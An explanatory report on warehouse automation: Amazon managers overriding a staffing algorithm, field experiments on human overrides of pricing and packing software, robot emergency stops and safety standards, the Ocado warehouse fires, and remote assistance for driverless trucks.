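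A common complaint was that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns. A tool that recalculates every three minutes can easily do this. If a jammed conveyor holds packages back for six minutes, the tool will calculate twice in a row that there are too many people downstream and recommend moving some of them away. Then the conveyor restarts and delivers the backlog to a team that is now too small.

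Managers also said the software pulled people off urgent work and stopped managers from reassigning idle staff. Some workers couldn't accept new tasks while different systems synchronized. One manager wanted the tool turned off until Amazon fixed it, because its staffing changes left packages circulating through the building instead of being processed the first time.

Another manager, quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), asked whether the software understood that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds, is far better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67 and under five feet tall. This is a fair objection to software that treats workers as interchangeable, but it is also a reason to record overrides, since a manager who assigns work by age and body size may be acting on prejudice.

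Some managers overrode the software less because it made mistakes than because they wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect their output. Amazon's documents describe overstaffed sites, managers who hid hours by editing time records, and others who used loopholes in the rules. According to IT之家, Amazon replied that these problems were neither widespread nor lasting, and that the messages came from a handful of managers in a channel set up to collect feedback on the pilot. A feedback channel will contain mostly complaints, so the messages are weak evidence of how often managers overrode the software across the company.

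### Amazon's case for enforcement

Amazon concluded that advice alone would not change behavior. One internal document argues that good recommendations are necessary but that manual changes and old habits can undermine even the best model. Another argues that Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers have to follow its recommendations. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," one document says. Amazon planned to limit how far a manager could depart from a recommendation, and one of its measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual interventions in staffing.

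Amazon said the premise of the July report was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that the quotations came from an early planning document, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. Both accounts could be accurate if managers made those decisions during the pilot and the plan was to take some of them away from managers later.

The argument about measurement has some merit, because if managers follow only the recommendations they already agree with, the results show very little about the others. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* makes a similar point, that constant overriding seemed to keep the system from working properly. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would learn how the software performs alone and never find out whether the managers would have done better.

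Amazon has tried something close to enforcement before. In the spring of 2019, executives told the people running a warehouse called BFI4 to rely on AutoFlow, an earlier staffing program that refreshed its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if something went wrong but were mostly told to leave it alone. The head of the shipping department remembered the message as "let the train run into the wall", so that the developers could learn from the failure. AutoFlow at first recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another, a former Amazon executive told BloombergQuint. It also overreacted to modest changes at first, and managers in 2026 were making the same complaint about a tool that recalculates five times as often.

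### Packers who choose a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses in China, an algorithm tells packers which items go in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers did not follow these instructions for 5.8% of packages. The packers typically chose a larger box, which takes more packing time and material and does more environmental harm, according to the study.

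The researchers distinguish two reasons why workers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution, as when a coat folds smaller than its listed size. In other cases the worker can't follow the instruction exactly, or doesn't want to. For example, an algorithm that tries to fill every box can easily require an arrangement that workers don't have time to figure out.

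Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages a worker would probably move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to make the packers obey. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the model had picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

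So faulty instructions caused part of what looked like disobedience. Almost a quarter of the targeted packages still went into a larger box, and the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if Alibaba had banned larger boxes. A staffing tool could similarly learn which moves managers keep refusing and recommend different ones.

### Merchants and fashion managers

In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*) found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool significantly reduced the profitability of its decisions on average. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. A likely explanation is that a new part has little sales history for the tool to use, while the merchant may know which cars it fits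 and how many are on the road. For a part with ten years of sales, the history is probably more useful than the merchant's opinion.

The largest test of overrides comes from Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialize in a clothing category can set a deeper one. Their overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The managers know about trends that are hard to put into data, but they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

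*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments at Zalando. The researchers blocked managers' overrides for some groups of products, keeping the algorithm's price, and allowed them for others. They had ranked the overrides in advance by comparing the profit margins that Zalando's software predicted under the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, all from the worse half of that ranking. The second lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, whatever their rank.

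| Overrides that the researchers blocked | Change in profit on those products |
|---|---|
| First experiment, worse-ranked half only | +237% |
| Second experiment, all overrides | −13%, which could be chance |
| Second experiment, worse-ranked half | +11%, which could be chance |
| Second experiment, better-ranked half | −32% |

If profit fell after overrides were blocked, those overrides had been making money. The better-ranked half clearly had been, so a company that banned all overrides to stop the bad ones would also have lost profitable ones.

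The size of the first result is less reliable than its direction. Blocking the same kind of override in the second experiment, the worse-ranked half, raised profit by only about a tenth, if at all. Percentages also become unreliable when the starting profit is close to zero, and in one part of the first experiment the products would have made a loss. Two weeks is also a short test for fashion. Blocking the discounts in the first experiment cut sales by 65%, and the company still has to deal with the clothes left unsold at the end of the season.

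### When overriding helped

Across these studies, people did best where the software had little relevant data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes research using a large retailer's records, in which managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when there was little historical data or conditions were uncertain. They did harm when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. In another study, covered in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers were slightly more likely to override a stocking model for parts with volatile demand, and they made better decisions than the model on those parts.

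People did worse where they followed a habit. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept postponing orders when the system recommended them and rushed to order when it didn't. An Amazon manager who keeps an extra worker every day, whatever the forecast, may also be acting out of habit. But a manager who keeps three people at a dock because the driver of a late truck has just called in is using information the software lacks.

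None of these experiments tested staffing, where a mistake shows up within the hour and affects other teams. They also don't justify removing the override altogether, because unsupervised software occasionally makes mistakes any person would catch. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes automatic pricing that put a textbook on sale for $23 million. In another case, software listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

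### What overrides do to the data

Hidden overrides can make software worse in the way managers complain about. Suppose the software assigns four packers and the manager quietly keeps a fifth, then edits the time record so the extra hours appear somewhere else. The five people pack 500 boxes in an hour. The software has a record of only four, so it calculates that each packs 125 boxes, when the true figure is 100. The next time there are 1,000 boxes to pack in an hour, it assigns eight people to a job that needs ten. The manager adds two more off the record, the boxes get packed, and the estimate stays at 125.

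An open override avoids that error but leaves another problem. If the manager keeps a fifth packer and no backlog forms, no one can tell from the data how four packers would have done. Anyone who judges the software by how often backlogs form will credit it with the manager's correction.

A slower system at Amazon, which plans staffing at more than 100 sortation centers up to 13 weeks ahead, is a good model for recording overrides. AWS says the company used to settle changes to these plans over video calls and kept no systematic record of them. Now staff at a site can see the projected effect of an override before submitting it. The system approves small overrides automatically and sends large ones to a regional manager. It records who made each override and when, the old and new values, and a code for the reason.

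AWS's list leaves out what happened after the override, which a company needs to know to judge it. For a staffing change, the record should also include the conditions at the time, such as the backlog and the next truck's departure, and the result an hour later. Late packages and paid hours are more useful results to record than whether the volume forecast was right. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, another large field experiment, supports an older finding that better forecasts don't necessarily bring better profits.

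A recorded reason can also improve the next recommendation. In Human-Guided Learning, a person tells the software that a special event is happening, such as a local holiday, and the algorithm estimates its effect. Aloysius, Brau and Siemsen tested the method in a laboratory experiment and a field study. It was more accurate than established ways of combining human judgment with a forecast, according to *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, though Walton College adds that it was not the most accurate method overall. A warehouse manager could similarly report a broken conveyor and let the software work out the staffing, since people can see that the conveyor has stopped but may be poor at estimating how that affects five other areas.

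Asking managers to record a reason for each override solves only part of the problem. A busy manager will pick the first code on the list, and even a reason given honestly can't show what would have happened without the override.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

The obvious way to judge overrides is to compare the hours when managers overrode the software with the hours when they followed it. In an invented example, a site has records of 1,000 staffing recommendations, each covering an hour. The work was ordinary in 800 of those hours and difficult in the other 200 because of late trucks, jams or absent staff.

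| Kind of hour | Manager's choice | Hours | Late packages per hour | Total late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Followed | 760 | 10 | 7,600 |
| Ordinary | Overrode | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Difficult | Followed | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Difficult | Overrode | 160 | 40 | 6,400 |

The raw averages are

followed: (7,600 + 2,400) ÷ 800 = 12.5 late packages an hour,

overrode: (480 + 6,400) ÷ 200 = 34.4 late packages an hour.

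An analyst who stopped there would report that overriding nearly triples the number of late packages, and might recommend enforcement. But the managers overrode mostly when things were already going wrong. In difficult hours their decisions cut late packages from 60 to 40, and in ordinary hours they raised them from 10 to 12. If the two choices really caused those differences, the overrides prevented

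160 × 20 − 40 × 2 = 3,120 late packages.

The same mistake can make managers look better than they are if they override mostly in easy hours. Zalando's category managers also chose which products to reprice, which is one reason Huelden and colleagues needed randomized experiments.

Sorting the hours into ordinary and difficult solved the problem here only because the table had a column for it, which real records often lack. A manager may override because half the team looks exhausted, and no sensor measures that. The analyst also has to sort the hours using facts from before the decision. If they label an hour "difficult" because many packages were late, a good override can make a difficult hour look ordinary by preventing the delays.

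Random assignment can account for differences between hours that nobody recorded. Managers could submit overrides as usual while the computer blocked a tenth of them at random. In the example, it would block 20 overrides, probably about 16 in difficult hours and four in ordinary ones. Those hours would average about 50 late packages, compared with 34.4 when the override went through, so the site would know that its managers were helping.

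This test would also make about 312 more packages late, and 20 hours may be too few to separate the effect from chance. A site could reduce the number of late packages by blocking only small changes, and it should never block an override made for safety. Even so, the test would delay far fewer packages than measuring the algorithm by enforcing it everywhere, and it would measure the managers as well.

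### Who may override, and on what terms

An area manager is usually the right person to override a recommendation about that area, because nobody else sees the work as closely. But keeping a worker there may leave another area short, and the manager has a reason to overlook that because their own area's output benefits. A shift lead responsible for the whole floor can settle such conflicts. Amazon's weekly planning system can wait a day for a regional manager's decision, but a staffing recommendation may be out of date in three minutes. A staffing override therefore has to take effect at once, and the shift lead can review the large ones later in the shift.

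Software could pick out the overrides worth reviewing, much as Zalando's ranking did. It would estimate how many late packages or extra hours each override was likely to cause, show the manager that estimate, and send the overrides with the worst estimates to the shift lead. The estimate comes from the same model the manager thinks is wrong, so it should prompt a second look but not block the override by itself.

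The override also needs to expire. The system recalculates about 200 times in a ten-hour shift. If an override lasted for only one recalculation, the manager would have to enter it 20 times an hour and would soon give up. If it lasted all day, people would stay where they were long after the late truck had gone. Thirty minutes with a simple renewal is a reasonable default, though sometimes it is better to end the override when a particular event happens, such as the truck's departure.

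A manager who overrides an instruction should be able to give a reason in a few seconds by choosing from a short list, with room for a comment. Collecting these reasons is useful only if someone acts on them.

| Reason the manager gives | What engineers can do about it |
|---|---|
| A brief slowdown | Require several low readings before the software moves anyone |
| Urgent work | Give the software truck departure times and priorities |
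| This worker can't do that job | Add training and medical limits to the staffing data |
| Packages are going around again | Suspend moves in that area and look for a fault |
| I want a spare person | Compare late packages with and without one over a month |

The system's instructions need to come with reasons, just as managers' overrides do. Interviews with Zalando's managers suggested that they distrusted the algorithm partly because they couldn't see how it reached its prices. The instruction "move two people to packing" gives a manager nothing to check. If it includes a forecast of 400 packages in the next half hour, a manager who has just watched the conveyor stop can see that the forecast doesn't account for the stoppage.

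Managers won't give honest reasons for overriding the software if overrides count against them, so Amazon's target of fewer manual interventions is risky. The number will fall if the software improves, but also if managers give up on correcting it or go back to hiding hours. A better target would be fewer recurring reasons whose cause nobody has fixed. Amazon should still discipline managers who edit time records, and they will have less motive to do it if Amazon judges them by late packages across the building and not only by their own area's output.

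As Shopifreaks points out, it is difficult to ask managers to trust software's decisions while holding them accountable for the results. If a site's rules require a manager to follow a recommendation despite objecting, the people who set those rules should be accountable for the results, and the site should record the objection.

Turning the whole system off needs different rules from a single override. During Amazon's test, the manager who wanted enforcement stopped had to ask in a chat channel and wait for a product manager to respond. That took minutes, but it might have taken hours on a Sunday night, and the site depended on one person in another office. Some managers asked for the site's own leaders to have the switch. Those leaders should probably have it, with a separate switch for each area, a log entry for each use, and an ordinary staffing plan ready for when the software is off.

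## Stopping warehouse robots safely and restarting them

A worker who steps in front of a loaded robot has about a second, so the robot has to stop without waiting for anyone's decision, whereas a manager can wait a few minutes for someone to switch off staffing software. Restarting is slower than stopping because people first have to find out where a thousand robots stopped and what is lying between them.

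### Why the stop doesn't depend on the AI

A vision model may not recognize a worker kneeling behind a box. A wireless network can lose a message, and the software coordinating the robots can crash. A stop that relied on any of these systems would tend to fail at a bad moment, because robots are most likely to be somewhere unexpected when one of these systems has gone wrong. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for a safety layer separate from the AI.

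Suppose a worker steps into an aisle to pick up a fallen carton as a robot approaches. A certified laser scanner on the front of the robot measures the distance to whatever is ahead, many times a second. Engineers have set a protective field, an area in front of the robot that must be empty. The scanner doesn't have to recognize the worker, because any object in the field counts, whether it is a leg, a carton or a broom.

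While the field is clear, the scanner sends a steady signal to a safety controller, a small computer running a short, fixed program. When the worker's leg enters the field, the signal stops, and the controller brakes the robot and cuts power to its drive motors. A broken cable also interrupts the signal and so stops the robot. The brakes usually work in a similar way, with electricity holding them open and springs closing them when power is lost.

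The robot reports its position to the coordinator only after it stops, and the coordinator can then send other robots around it. The worker is no less safe if that message never arrives. The AI can slow the robot earlier, for example when a camera shows someone walking toward the aisle, but it can't release the brakes.

### What the standards require

The main standard for warehouse robots is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) includes autonomous mobile robots and "bots" in this category but excludes trucks guided only by rails. Robots like Ocado's, which run on tracks on top of a storage grid, may therefore fall outside the standard.

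TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) describes the first edition of the standard, which lists 27 safety functions and sets a minimum reliability for each. Detecting people and controlling the brakes both need performance level d, the second highest of five. At that level, a function fails dangerously less than once per million hours of operation, on average. A thousand robots that each work 16 hours a day run for a total of about 5.8 million hours a year, so the fleet could have as many as five or six such failures a year in a single function and still meet the standard. After each failure, one robot wouldn't stop if someone stood in its way. Regular tests of the scanners and brakes are supposed to find the fault before that happens.

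An older European standard only required the detector to send a signal that allowed the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts or its load touch a stationary person, so the manufacturer has to test the scanner, controller and brakes together. If the site turns off person detection, for example to let a truck dock with a conveyor, the truck may go no faster than 0.3 meters per second where it has half a meter of clearance around it, and the site has to mark the area.

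TÜV Rheinland also points out that the standard sets no reliability level for steering and doesn't cover people who walk toward a truck or step sideways into its path. Workers make both movements all day, so a site has to deal with them through its layout and speed limits.

The current edition dates from 2023. Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) reports that it sets maximum distances between emergency stop devices and describes when trucks may go faster in restricted zones. CEN's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the European version, has separate clauses for three kinds of stop:

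- A normal stop brings the truck safely to rest in ordinary use.
- An operational stop leaves the motors powered while the control system checks that the truck stays still, so it can set off again quickly.
- An emergency stop is for a person who sees danger. Under EU machinery law, releasing the button may only permit a restart, and someone has to start the machine separately.

A different standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers robot arms, such as those that pick items out of containers. It requires an emergency stop that a person can trigger and a protective stop that safety devices such as scanners and gate switches can trigger. If a person could be caught between an arm and the robots in a lane beside it, the site needs to check that stopping either one also stops the other.

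### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot keeps moving at full speed while the scanner and controller react, and then it brakes. With speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration d,

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × d).

Suppose a robot drives at 2 meters per second, its safety layer reacts in 0.3 seconds, and its brakes slow it by 2 meters per second every second. It travels 0.6 meters before braking and 1.0 meter while braking, so the protective field has to reach at least 1.6 meters ahead.

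| Case | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, as above | 0.60 m | 1.00 m | 1.60 m |
| Half the speed | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.55 m |
| 2 m/s, brakes half as strong | 0.60 m | 2.00 m | 2.60 m |
| 2 m/s, stop sent over a network that adds half a second | 1.60 m | 1.00 m | 2.60 m |
| 0.3 m/s, person detection off | 0.09 m | 0.02 m | 0.11 m |

Half a second of network delay adds as much stopping distance as losing half the braking force, and a lost message would add far more. Driving more slowly helps most, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

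These distances are for a person who stands still. Another standard, ISO 13855, deals with people who approach a hazard. Motion and Mechatronics, a trade publication, gives the formula for a moving machine when nobody knows which direction the person will come from:

S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

K is the person's speed and T is the total time the machine needs to stop. SM is the distance the machine moves in that time, DDS allows for how far someone can reach past the edge of the detection zone, and Z covers other allowances. Someone walking at 1.6 meters per second toward the robot above covers 2.1 meters in the 1.3 seconds it takes to stop. Adding the distance the robot travels in that time gives a safe distance of about 3.7 meters before any allowances. In a narrow aisle, a detection zone that long would stop the robot for every shelf and passerby, so sites try to keep walkways and robot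 lanes apart.

### One robot, a zone or the whole floor

The cost of a stop depends mostly on how many robots it affects and how long they take to restart. The table assumes a floor of 1,000 robots and the earlier downtime cost of $20,000 per hour.

| What stops | When it makes sense | Example | Lost output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | Something is in its path | 15 seconds, with ten others stuck behind it | About $1 |
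| A zone | A worker has to enter, or an item has fallen | 100 robots for 10 minutes | About $330 |
| The whole floor | Fire, or the coordinator is sending robots to the wrong places | 10 minutes, then a gradual restart with an average wait of 19 minutes | About $9,700 |

If the only button within reach stops the whole building, people will hesitate to press it for a fallen carton, and someone may reach in between moving robots instead. People are more willing to press the button early if it stops only a small zone. But a robot just outside that zone can still push a stopped pod onto the person inside, so the stopped area has to extend past where the person works by at least the robots' stopping distance.

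Stopping every robot at once can also be dangerous. A robot that halts under a fire door may keep it from closing, and one in an exit route blocks people who are leaving. Site engineers can mark these as places where robots may never wait, and have the coordinator move robots out of them before a stop when there is time. The emergency button should still stop robots immediately, so the site also needs someone who can push a stopped robot out of the way.

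### When robots lose contact with the coordinator

A robot that loses contact with the coordinator can still avoid hitting people, because its safety layer is on board, but it depends on the coordinator for permission to drive further. The coordinator usually grants that permission for one short stretch at a time. VDA 5050, an interface developed in Germany for driverless vehicles, splits each route into a released part and a part that is only planned. If the connection fails, the vehicle drives to the end of the released part and waits there.

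The length of that stretch is a compromise. A robot moving at 2 meters per second with eight meters released can keep going for four seconds without contact, long enough to cover many brief dropouts. If only one meter were released, every small gap in the wireless signal would stop it. But a longer stretch blocks more of the floor when a robot loses contact, because the robot could be anywhere along it and the coordinator has to treat all of it as occupied.

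The coordinator also mustn't give that space to another robot just because time has passed. The silent robot may still be there, so the coordinator must wait until the robot reports that it has left or a person checks that the space is empty. If the coordinator fails, every robot reaches the end of its stretch and stops within seconds. The simple local rules for crowded robots that Harvard's researchers studied might let some robots move slowly to parking places, but a site would need to test that on its own floor before relying on it.

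### How a worker enters a robot area

A worker who needs to fetch a fallen item should request entry at a gate rather than duck under a barrier. The coordinator then sends robots out of the zone and stops assigning routes through it. The safety controller independently checks that any robots still in the zone have stopped, because the coordinator's all-clear may be based on an old position. The controller then blocks their drives and unlocks the gate.

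A worker entering the zone takes a key from the gate, and the robots can't restart without it. If three people go in, each takes a key, so the first one out can't restart the robots around the other two. The last person out returns their key and presses a reset button outside the zone. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the summary of ISO 13855, covers where manual safety controls are placed relative to people inside the safeguarded space. The reset button should be out of reach from inside, and whoever presses it should be able to see the whole zone.

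Some robot areas have no room for a person. At Ocado's warehouse in Andover, England, robots ran on top of two blocks of stacked containers, which the company calls grids. Each grid was about 120 meters long, 80 wide and six high, and Ocado had not designed either for people to enter.

### The Andover fire

At 1:41 AM on February 5, 2019, an electrical arc started a fire at Ocado's Andover warehouse while a robot was charging, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019). This report is the main account of the fire and draws on footage from the warehouse's security cameras. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* adds that the fault was in a battery charging unit and set fire to a plastic lid on the robot.

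A system that sampled the air for smoke failed to detect the fire. An engineer saw it at 2:15, and Ocado's engineers tried to put it out themselves instead of calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff then switched them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly during that time. When staff realized the fire was still burning, they turned the sprinklers back on and called for help, about an hour after the fire had started.

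By then the fire was deep in the grid, where nobody could reach it. Several hundred firefighters and support staff fought it over four days with water, foam and high-pressure lances, but the building was a total loss. Police also cleared the surrounding area for a time because of pressurized refrigerants on the site, according to Ocado Group's *Andover update* (2019).

An emergency stop would have done little here because the robot was already stopped at its charger. Cutting drive power stops the wheels but leaves the energy in the battery. A site with battery robots also needs a way to disconnect the chargers and move other robots away from a burning one, but moving them conflicts with stopping the whole floor at once.

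People at Andover had the authority and the means to turn off the sprinklers, and doing so helped the fire grow. Turning off sprinklers is occasionally right, for instance when one bursts above dry stock, but it should require a second person and a call to the fire service first. The fire authority had a long-standing policy of promoting sprinklers, which gave it some reason to blame the people who turned them off, but it also had footage and data on the sprinklers' output to support its account. It is harder to tell how much more of the building burned because of the five minutes without sprinklers, since the detector's failure had already let the fire burn for half an hour.

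Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), a second report two months later, says it is difficult to see how the loss could have been prevented. That judgment mostly concerns the firefighters, who arrived after the delay. The two reports also disagree on basic facts about the site, with the first giving more than 500 robots and the second more than 1,000.

Ocado Group (2020) wrote off £111.8 million for the warehouse and related assets. Insurance covered much of the loss, including £78.6 million that Ocado recorded in 2021. The company planned to cut 400 jobs.

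Ocado removed the plastic lids, which it said had no practical purpose, and added smoke detectors close to the equipment, according to Euronews (2019). It also planned to add heat sensors to the room-temperature grid, since only the chilled grid had them. The type of charging unit involved had been used only at Andover.

### The Erith fire

On July 16, 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, in southeast London, and started a fire. Someone called the fire brigade at 12:42 PM. About 800 staff had left before the crews arrived, and nobody reported an injury, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). The fire was deep in the structure, and around 100 firefighters took until 2:17 the next morning to bring it under control.

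The sprinklers worked, and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). Ocado credits this to measures it took after the Andover fire. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own work, and the fires differed in other ways. The Erith fire began in the middle of a working day with hundreds of people in the building, while the Andover fire burned for half an hour at night before anyone noticed. Ocado's statement also doesn't explain why three robots were in the same place, which a buyer of such a system would most want to know.

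The Erith site was delivering orders again within two days, at first using stock sent from elsewhere, and robots there fulfilled their first orders within a week. In September, Ocado did not expect to return to full capacity until the end of November, more than four months after the fire, because it had chosen to keep extra safety measures in place for a time (Ocado Group, *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement*, 2021). The 300,000 lost orders were partly cancellations and partly orders Ocado never took because it had fewer delivery slots. It expected a net cost of about £10 million after insurance. The fire had left 99% of the grid undamaged, so most of the lost trade came from the slow return to full capacity.

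There are few good public accounts of robot accidents in warehouses in 2025 and 2026, but the accidents themselves may not be rare. MHW Magazine's *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist*, from December 2026, warns of collisions where forklifts, pedestrians and automated vehicles share the same space. In June 2026, a fire destroyed much of a medical distribution center in Tracy, California. The fire is not known to have involved robots, but it matters for any plan that relies on sprinklers. FireRescue1's *Failed water systems hamper response to massive Calif. medical warehouse fire* (2026) reports that firefighters found the building's sprinklers inoperable and the hydrants at low pressure, which left the hydrants of little use as a backup.

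### Restarting the floor

Before a restart, someone has to confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If the coordinator sent two robots to the same spot, it will do so again when it is turned back on. One person should be in charge of the restart and have the authority to refuse it, even when managers are pressing to get a truck out on time.

The next step is to find the robots. The coordinator has a last known position for each one, but some may have rolled further while braking, and workers may have pushed others aside. Many robots can read a marker on the floor and report where they are. The software compares each report with its map, and a person goes to look at any robot that doesn't match or doesn't respond. Suppose 1,000 robots stop and 2% of them need a visit. If two technicians split those 20 robots and spend three minutes on each, they finish in half an hour.

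Technicians also have to clear the routes, because pods may have shifted, items may have fallen, and one disabled robot in a main lane can hold up hundreds of others. A robot that restarts with a route from before the stop may drive into space the coordinator has since assigned to another robot, so the coordinator should cancel every old route and issue new ones from the confirmed positions.

Then the robots can go back to work in groups, because starting all of them at once could overload the coordinator and crowd the lanes. If the site starts 50 every two minutes, the last of 1,000 robots will start after 38 minutes, and the average wait will be 19 minutes. Between groups, the person in charge can check that jams and missed deliveries aren't rising, and pause if they are. The first group should work on orders for the next trucks, in a part of the floor where nobody is still clearing up.

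### When stops are too frequent

Managers rightly complain that safety stops reduce output. Suppose loose plastic wrap and badly placed pallets make each robot stop 20 times in a ten-hour shift, for 15 seconds each time. Each robot loses five minutes, or less than 1% of the shift. But if every stop also holds up ten robots behind it, the floor could lose up to 9% of its output. A technician who clears the same false alarm all night will also eventually tape over a scanner or leave detection switched off.

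Telling people not to do this probably won't be enough. The robots already record where they stop, so engineers can list the ten worst places each week and fix them by moving a pallet, trimming the wrap or widening a lane. A scanner can also use a shorter field when the robot drives slowly, because a slower robot needs less distance to stop.

Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* notes that vehicles usually obey the speed limits for areas with people even when no one is there. This accounts for some of the lost output without protecting anyone. If a site can reliably keep people out of an area, with gates and keys like those above, the robots can go faster there under conditions set by the 2023 standard. Paying for gates is a better way to increase output than weakening the scanners.

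Technicians sometimes need to turn detection off, for example to drive a damaged robot out of a corner. The controller can require a key for this, limit the robot to 0.3 meters per second and turn detection back on after a few minutes. It should also log each use so that staff can spot a robot that needs the key every night and repair it.

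## Supervising driverless trucks from a distance

Unlike a warehouse robot, which can stop where it is and wait for a technician, a driverless truck at highway speed has to find somewhere to stop, and the people who can help it may be in another state. Its operator therefore relies on remote assistance, in which a person at a distance responds to a query from the vehicle or guides it. One person can supervise many trucks this way, as long as they don't all need help at once.

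### A run from depot to depot

Suppose a trailer of evening orders has to go from a warehouse near Dallas to another near Houston. A yard truck, a short tractor that moves trailers around a site, pulls the trailer from its dock door to a departure bay. A technician couples it to the driverless truck and checks the tires, brakes, lights and air lines, then cleans and tests the cameras and other sensors. This inspection has to catch more than a driver's would, because nobody will be in the cab to smell a hot brake on the road.

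A dispatcher then decides whether to release the truck. The receiving depot must have a free bay, and the operator must have approved the truck for the weather and roadworks on its route. Intervening is easiest before the truck leaves, because it can wait in its bay without endangering anyone.

On the highway, the truck steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself until it encounters something unusual. Transport Topics describes how a truck run by Aurora, a self-driving systems developer, came upon a funeral procession with a police officer on a motorcycle directing traffic. The truck slowed and contacted a remote specialist, who looked at the scene and advised it to proceed.

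At its destination, the truck parks in an arrival bay and a yard truck takes the trailer to a dock. Yard trucks are starting to become driverless too. Outrider, a Colorado company, has built one with a robotic arm that connects the trailer's brake lines. A depot may then have two suppliers, each with its own remote team, and its manager needs to know which team can move a vehicle that has stopped between their areas. It also helps if someone on site can drive the yard truck by hand.

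Driverless highway freight is still small but growing quickly. Aurora had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Nobody sits at the wheel of its newest trucks, though on some trips a roadside assistance worker rides in the rear seat without supervising the driving. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush, an engineering company, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by the end of 2026. Volvo and its partners have started a service in Texas, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued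 to have the rules repealed.

### What the remote staff may do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of driverless vehicles how they use remote staff. Only one of them, Aurora, mainly runs trucks. Aurora (2026) replied that its specialists can give a truck information or advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate it, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Other operators set different limits on what remote staff can do.

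| Operator | What remote staff may do | Usual one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility (shuttles) | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 milliseconds |
| Waymo (taxis) | Give advice, which the car can reject | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla (taxis) | Take control and drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

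*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. A depot manager would most want this figure because it largely determines how many people the operator needs.

The report also identifies the delays in the table as a concern. They matter a great deal for remote driving, since a truck at 65 mph travels about seven meters in a quarter of a second. They matter less for advice to a vehicle that has already stopped, unless the person is judging a gap in moving traffic. A long queue for help is usually the bigger problem.

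Every company assured the senator that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A vehicle can reject advice that would make it hit something it has detected. When it requests help because its software can't resolve a situation, it is much less able to check the answer, so it can easily act on the remote assistant's mistakes.

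Remote assistants need to be alert and unhurried. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts at sites in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. They must leave their workstations during breaks, and the company restricts phones and irrelevant conversation in the room. It also records every session under the specialist's identity, which many companies don't yet do for their AI agents. Even with these rules, 12 hours is a long time to stay ready for a question that may need an answer within seconds.

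### Stopping in a safe place

If nobody answers or the connection fails, the vehicle has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling off the road. Aurora's safety rules require that a missing reply not affect the truck's safety. The truck would make a safe maneuver by itself, such as leaving the freeway.

When a driverless truck has to stop, an exit with a truck stop is better than a wide shoulder, and a shoulder is much better than a traffic lane. A truck that has only lost its connection can keep driving until it reaches a good place. One with a failing brake or a blinded sensor may have to stop on the nearest shoulder, and some stretches of road don't have one.

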